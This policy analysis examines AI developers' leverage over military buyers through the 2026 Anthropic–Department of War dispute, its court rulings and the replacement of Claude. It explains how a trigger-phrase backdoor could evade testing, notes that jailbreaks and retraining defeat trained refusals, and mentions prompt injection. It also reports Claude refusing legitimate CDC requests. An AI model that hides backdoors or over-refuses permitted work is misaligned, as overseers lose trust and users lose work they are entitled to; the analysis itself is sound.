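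OpenAI's control still depends on the department's cooperation. Its engineers need security clearances and permission to enter the network, and the government can withdraw both. OpenAI could also withdraw the engineers. The model would probably keep answering prompts without them, as an aircraft can keep flying for a while without the manufacturer's technicians, but the department would have more trouble diagnosing faults and updating the classifiers.

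Google's terms are known mainly from press reports. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to make its Gemini models available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to 9to5Google, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". The company has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

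Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes these terms as more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had tried to prevent the deal, described the veto and filter clauses in much the same way in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Google may still run the filters under such terms, but the buyer can ask it to loosen them, so they give Google little leverage over the buyer unless it is willing to break its contract.

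### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can also influence use without any connection to the buyer's systems, by training the model to refuse certain requests. This training is part of the weights, so it still applies when the model runs on a classified network. The fixed limit reportedly built into Ukraine's HIMARS launchers is similar.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. The agency had legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but safeguards meant for the general public can flag such questions as suspicious. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court order does not say whether the refusals came from the model's training or from separate classifiers, which would have been much easier to change.

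Even a low refusal rate could matter when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps by itself. If each step has a chance r of triggering a refusal, and any refusal stops the work, the chance of finishing k steps is

(1 − r)ᵏ

With a refusal rate of 1 per cent per step, an agent would finish a 50-step task only about 60 per cent of the time if refusals were independent. In practice, refusals tend to cluster around sensitive subjects, so they might never interrupt a logistics agent but might immediately stop one that chooses targets.

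A developer cannot rely on trained refusals to block a use, though, because a user can rephrase the request or split it into parts that look harmless. In discussing Fable 5, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to jailbreaks that work in specific circumstances. A buyer with full access to the weights can also retrain the model to comply, so refusals give the developer of an open-weight model very little control. It is not public whether the department or its contractors have the access and permission to retrain Claude Gov.

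The buyer can also check for refusals before it relies on the model. The department tests each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real work. Testers can ask the model to help plan an air strike and see whether it refuses. If it does, they can request a different version or give the task to another company's model.

The clause that Google and OpenAI accepted lets the department use the model for any lawful purpose, but the model may still decline requests it was trained to refuse. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract within 180 days. A developer that signs such a contract and then delivers a model that refuses many requests would face a dispute about whether it had supplied what the department paid for.

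### Control over the next version

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement, because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. The cloud companies and the department run security tests and their own evaluations on each new model before anyone can use it in operations. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but does not supervise the evaluations.

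Anthropic therefore cannot push a change onto the department's systems by itself. But it decides what the new model contains, and the government's case came to depend on this. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version, altered to fail or refuse in ways testers would miss. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an appeals judge who found it reasonable to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design". The California judge saw no evidence that it would, and observed that many of the department's software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

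Testing can catch an accidental fault if it is common enough. Suppose that a new model goes wrong on a fraction f of ordinary prompts. The chance that n random test prompts all miss the fault is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The department would need about 30,000 test prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one prompt in 10,000. A computer can run that many quickly, but people may take much longer to check the answers.

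Random testing is far less useful against deliberate sabotage. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase. Testers would have almost no chance of guessing the phrase, just as they could not guess the trigger for a switch hidden in a chip. The buyer's best protection is the old model, which it still has. The buyer can run both versions on the same prompts, investigate the differences and refuse the replacement if it is not satisfied.

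Sabotage would also make a poor bargaining tool, for the same reasons as a hidden kill switch. An open refusal to supply the next version is easier to use as leverage because the developer can announce it, attach a demand, and keep its promise to deliver the model if the buyer meets that demand.

Anthropic did not make that threat. Before the administration acted against it, Anthropic said it would prefer to keep serving the department with its two restrictions in place, and offered to help move the work to another supplier without disrupting operations.

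### How a frozen model ages

If the developer stopped delivering new versions, the copy on a classified network would keep working. Weights do not wear out with use, unlike the aircraft in the earlier model of an air force without spare parts, where each flying hour brought the next failure closer. An engineer can also back up the weights in case a copy is damaged. The computers do wear out, so the armed force still needs chips, replacement parts and maintenance staff.

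The model's information goes out of date, however. A model trained in the spring contains nothing about a radar that an enemy first used in the summer. Analysts can put a report on the radar into the prompt, which is easier than rebuilding an F-35's mission data file, but they have to know that the model lacks it. Newly discovered weaknesses also stay in the weights. A hostile document might contain hidden instructions that the old model follows and a newer one would ignore. The buyer could add filters, but it would have to write and maintain them itself.

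The frozen copy also falls behind newer models. If new versions normally arrive at regular intervals and the cutoff comes at a random moment, the buyer misses the first one after half an interval on average. In a hypothetical case with a new version every four months, the buyer would miss the first after about two months and be three versions behind after a year.

A buyer could measure the gap by comparing how its frozen copy and the newest model score on the same benchmark. One such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether an AI system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

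The frozen model could keep most of its military value even if newer models scored much higher on benchmarks. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, so early scores are low and later progress can look very steep. A model that summarised intercepted messages well in March would still summarise them well in November. Performance in the field also depends on whether the model can reach the right data and whether officers know when to trust it.

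How engineers connect a model to its task can also greatly affect how well it performs. A buyer cut off from new versions might therefore make up for some of the loss by improving its own software around the old model.

For some work, how a model performs relative to an opponent's matters more than how well it performs on its own. If an enemy's new model can find software flaws that the buyer's old one misses, the buyer's networks become less safe even though its own model has not changed. This may be why American officials continued to deal with Anthropic after excluding it. Anthropic announced Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work on 7 April, about five weeks after the department labelled the company a risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, began deploying Mythos in April. Officials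 seem to have thought that, for at least one important task, an older model or another company's model was not good enough.

The department's policy makes new versions more important. Hegseth's January memorandum says the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". It orders officials to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying AI. If commanders plan around having the newest model, losing it will hurt them more than it would hurt a force used to working with last year's.

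The 30-day target also leaves testers less time to search for the altered updates that the department told the courts it feared, though a slower schedule would leave users further behind. The memorandum accepts this kind of trade-off, since it says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

The same memorandum tells programme managers to use modular designs, so that they can replace one component without the main contractor's help. An armed force with such a design could respond to one developer's cutoff by installing a rival's latest model, although it would have to test the replacement and adapt its prompts and tools. When the Google deal was announced, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Fortune reported that by early May OpenAI,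 xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted terms similar to Google's. A developer that withholds its next model has much less leverage if several competitors are ready to deliver theirs, unless, as with Mythos, its model can do something the others cannot.

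## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In February 2026 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept new contract terms or lose its government business. Anthropic refused, and the department began removing Claude from its systems. The dispute tested how much leverage an AI developer and its own government have over each other.

Anthropic entered the dispute in a strong position. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The department had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

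### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both limits in three months of emails with Under Secretary Emil Michael. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered. A promise to obey the law does not fully answer this concern, since a use may be lawful only because Congress has never thought about it.

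The department seems to have objected less to the two limits than to a supplier setting them. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei in February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* likewise argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can create an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. European governments have much the same worry about the F-35.

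Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If they did propose this, it is understandable that officers disliked it, since a commander may have only minutes to decide. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

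### The deadline and the two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's product on national-security grounds. He would also stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency.

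Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the government require companies to fill orders it needs for national defence.

The two threats rest on opposite premises. To use the Defense Production Act, the government would have to treat Claude as essential to national security, and to exclude Anthropic it would have to treat Claude as a danger. The threats are still compatible as bargaining tactics, because carrying out either one would free the department from Anthropic's restrictions.

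Compelling Anthropic under the Act would have countered a developer's leverage more directly, because the department could have kept the model and removed the conditions. The department already had a working copy of Claude that Anthropic could neither monitor nor switch off, but it lacked permission for the two prohibited uses and needed Anthropic to supply later versions. It never invoked the Act, so no court has decided whether the department can use it to override a developer's usage policy or force a company to train a model for tasks the company objects to.

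Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the company had never objected to particular military operations and accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### The exclusion orders

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

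The ban on other companies' dealings was by far the larger threat. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year, while the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's annual value. The US government can punish a supplier through its other customers, which a foreign air force could hardly do to Lockheed Martin.

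On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell in the first days of September.

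Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He may have seen the designation as a way to get Anthropic to sign, after which the department could lift it. If so, the department was trying to use the designation as leverage, with a clear demand and a prospect of relief.

But Anthropic had little assurance that conceding would bring relief. Hegseth had called his decision final, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. If the department would have distrusted Anthropic even after it signed, the company was about as likely to be punished either way and had little to gain by signing.

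### What Michael feared

The department's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become more dangerous during the negotiations. He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations and become increasingly hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation.

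From this he concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's limits. He also feared that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases and backdoors.

There is little evidence about the operation. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on it to a company that supplied the department with software. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's legality or morality. Anthropic took no known action to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

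Michael soon dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and the government instead cited the risk of a tampered update. Anthropic replied that the department tested every new version itself.

Amodei had also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. A company planning to exploit the department's dependence would have had little reason to offer this, because the move would end that dependence. But the offer could not prove how Anthropic would behave in future, and the department was entitled to prefer a supplier it trusted.

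### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it was challenging designations under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the full record on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. But she found that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a chance to respond before punishing it.

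Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. She found no discussion of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the department acted only when he rejected its terms. Lin answered that the department had worked happily with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years. This answer is incomplete because Hegseth changed the policy in January 2026, and the department's earlier goodwill is weak evidence of how he would have treated a quiet refusal after that.

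The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation. If the department feared a tampered model on its classified networks, it could remove the model from them without stopping defence contractors from using Claude in unrelated commercial work, or stopping agencies with no role in national security from using it. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

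Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The law at issue in her case, section 3252 of Title 10, defines that risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as covering covert acts and hacking, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She saw no articulable basis for expecting Anthropic to commit sabotage.

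The department had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he had not discussed any. Anthropic lost on one main claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

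### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

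On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, for three main reasons:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent.
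- On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.
- The dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

The judges also described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A military buyer could reasonably worry that Claude may weigh the buyer's instructions against Anthropic's principles. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

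This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic planning sabotage, which makes it harder to rebut than Michael's original case. But much of it would apply to any frontier model. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the one Anthropic made for the military.

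On the First Amendment, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It also found that the department had treated Anthropic fairly by notifying the company promptly after the exclusion and then letting it contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had already criticised Hegseth's decision in strong terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that her dissent concerned the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and she presumably thought that Anthropic fell outside it. (The summary actually has her arguing that the company fell within the definition, which looks like a missing "not", since that was the majority's view.)

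### Why the courts reached opposite results

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
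| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the measures took effect | Sufficient afterwards |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin thought it absurd to call an American company an adversary for being stubborn in negotiations, but the law before the D.C. Circuit does not use the word "adversary". It also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. If "manipulate" includes openly training a model to refuse certain tasks, Anthropic's ordinary safety work could qualify. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's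 words suggest it had other threats in mind.

The 2018 law also lets an agency delay notice when it faces an urgent national-security need, so the government could more easily defend acting first and hearing Anthropic's objections later.

The courts also worked from different records. Lin's included the posts by Trump and Hegseth, because Anthropic was challenging them directly, and she admitted Michael's friendly email of 4 March as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law. By the time the court ruled, the department had considered Anthropic's objections and issued its decision, which the company received in early June.

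However, the statutes and records cannot fully explain the disagreement. The same First Amendment applies in both courts, but the judges took different views of why the department acted. They also interpreted the operation differently. Katsas saw a dispute that left the department uncertain about Claude, while Lin stressed that Amodei had settled the question before the designation.

Both courts might be partly right. The department had a plausible reason to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it could not accept, but it went much further than that reason required. Simply ending the contract and hiring another supplier would probably have been lawful under either ruling.

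### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given the notice Congress required.

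The outcome matters to other suppliers because a company that makes radios or engines also builds limits into its products and sometimes argues about contract terms. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". CCIA, a technology industry association, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

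The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and American appeals courts rarely grant such requests.

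The government has appealed Lin's March injunction. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed Lin's August judgment.

For now, Anthropic has won against the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings and one of the two designations, but the other designation is still in force and is enough by itself to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

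### Replacing Claude

By February 2026, contractors had built Claude into their own products, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use for intelligence and targeting. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

Contractors bore some of the burden of dropping Claude. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and disrupted work, had to re-engineer products they sold to the government, and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude's help. The associations supported Anthropic, but their members include its competitors, which had less reason to exaggerate on its behalf.

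The department looked widely for replacements. In April, generals and combatant commands were calling small defence AI companies, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

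On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

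If Michael's figure is right, the department replaced nine tenths of its use of Claude in 195 days. By then it had slightly missed its own 180-day deadline, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it finished in September. At the average pace since February, the last tenth would have taken about three more weeks, or longer if the systems left until last were the hardest to move.

This was still very quick by the standards of military supply. Bronk thought Britain would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35. The department could move faster because several companies already sold models that could do much of Claude's work, and it could install them on computers it was already using. It also kept Claude running during the changeover, and a supplier has little leverage over a buyer that can keep the old product until the new one is ready.

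The performance of the replacements is less certain. Michael had a strong incentive to call the transition a success. Another official told Vincent that he could do four hours of work on government systems in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But he blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. His experience is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves, and it is no evidence about performance on the classified networks.

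The department's new suppliers accepted the "lawful use" wording it wanted. OpenAI's and Google's terms also mention mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so they differ from Anthropic's mainly in who decides what those limits mean. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though OpenAI was a direct competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot check how restrictive the safeguards are.

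### The government's interest in Mythos

About a month after the designation, the government wanted another Anthropic product, a new cybersecurity model called Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it and gave some government partners access. On 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on the model. News reports that month said the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had started to deploy it.

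Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. Officials could argue that an agency might safely use Mythos to look for flaws in software, where its own engineers can check each finding, and still refuse to rely on Claude in a military operation. But the government gave the court no evidence to explain the difference.

Mythos was probably Anthropic's best source of leverage, because no other company's model seemed able to replace it at the time. The company could have demanded an end to the designation in return for access. It does not appear to have done so, and it offered national-security customers free help securing critical software. It may not have wanted to confirm the department's fear that it would use its technology to dictate terms. It may also have thought the software flaws too urgent to bargain over.

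### What each side gained and lost

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost one of its most prominent customers. It expected the full measures to eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. Lin's injunction prevented much of that damage. One partner had already switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The government pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because the injunction was already in force, but the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to keep its limits.

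This made the company unusually hard to pressure. A firm that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have had far more to lose by refusing, and would probably have signed. Anthropic also stood to lose more by complying than a contract was worth, since Amodei had built its reputation on safety and the company said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

The department gained suppliers that accept its terms and no longer depends on a single model. But it spent more than half a year on a migration, lost access to new versions of a model that Hegseth had praised, and suffered a serious defeat in the California court. Neither the department nor Anthropic got the other to accept its terms.

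The exclusion may have influenced other companies more than it influenced Anthropic. Lin thought that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the likely audience was other AI developers and defence contractors. If a developer now drops a restriction before the department objects, there will be no dispute to record, just as there is none when a buyer gives up a plan for fear of a cutoff. Some companies may instead decide that military work is not worth the risk, but two or three willing rivals would be enough to keep the department supplied.
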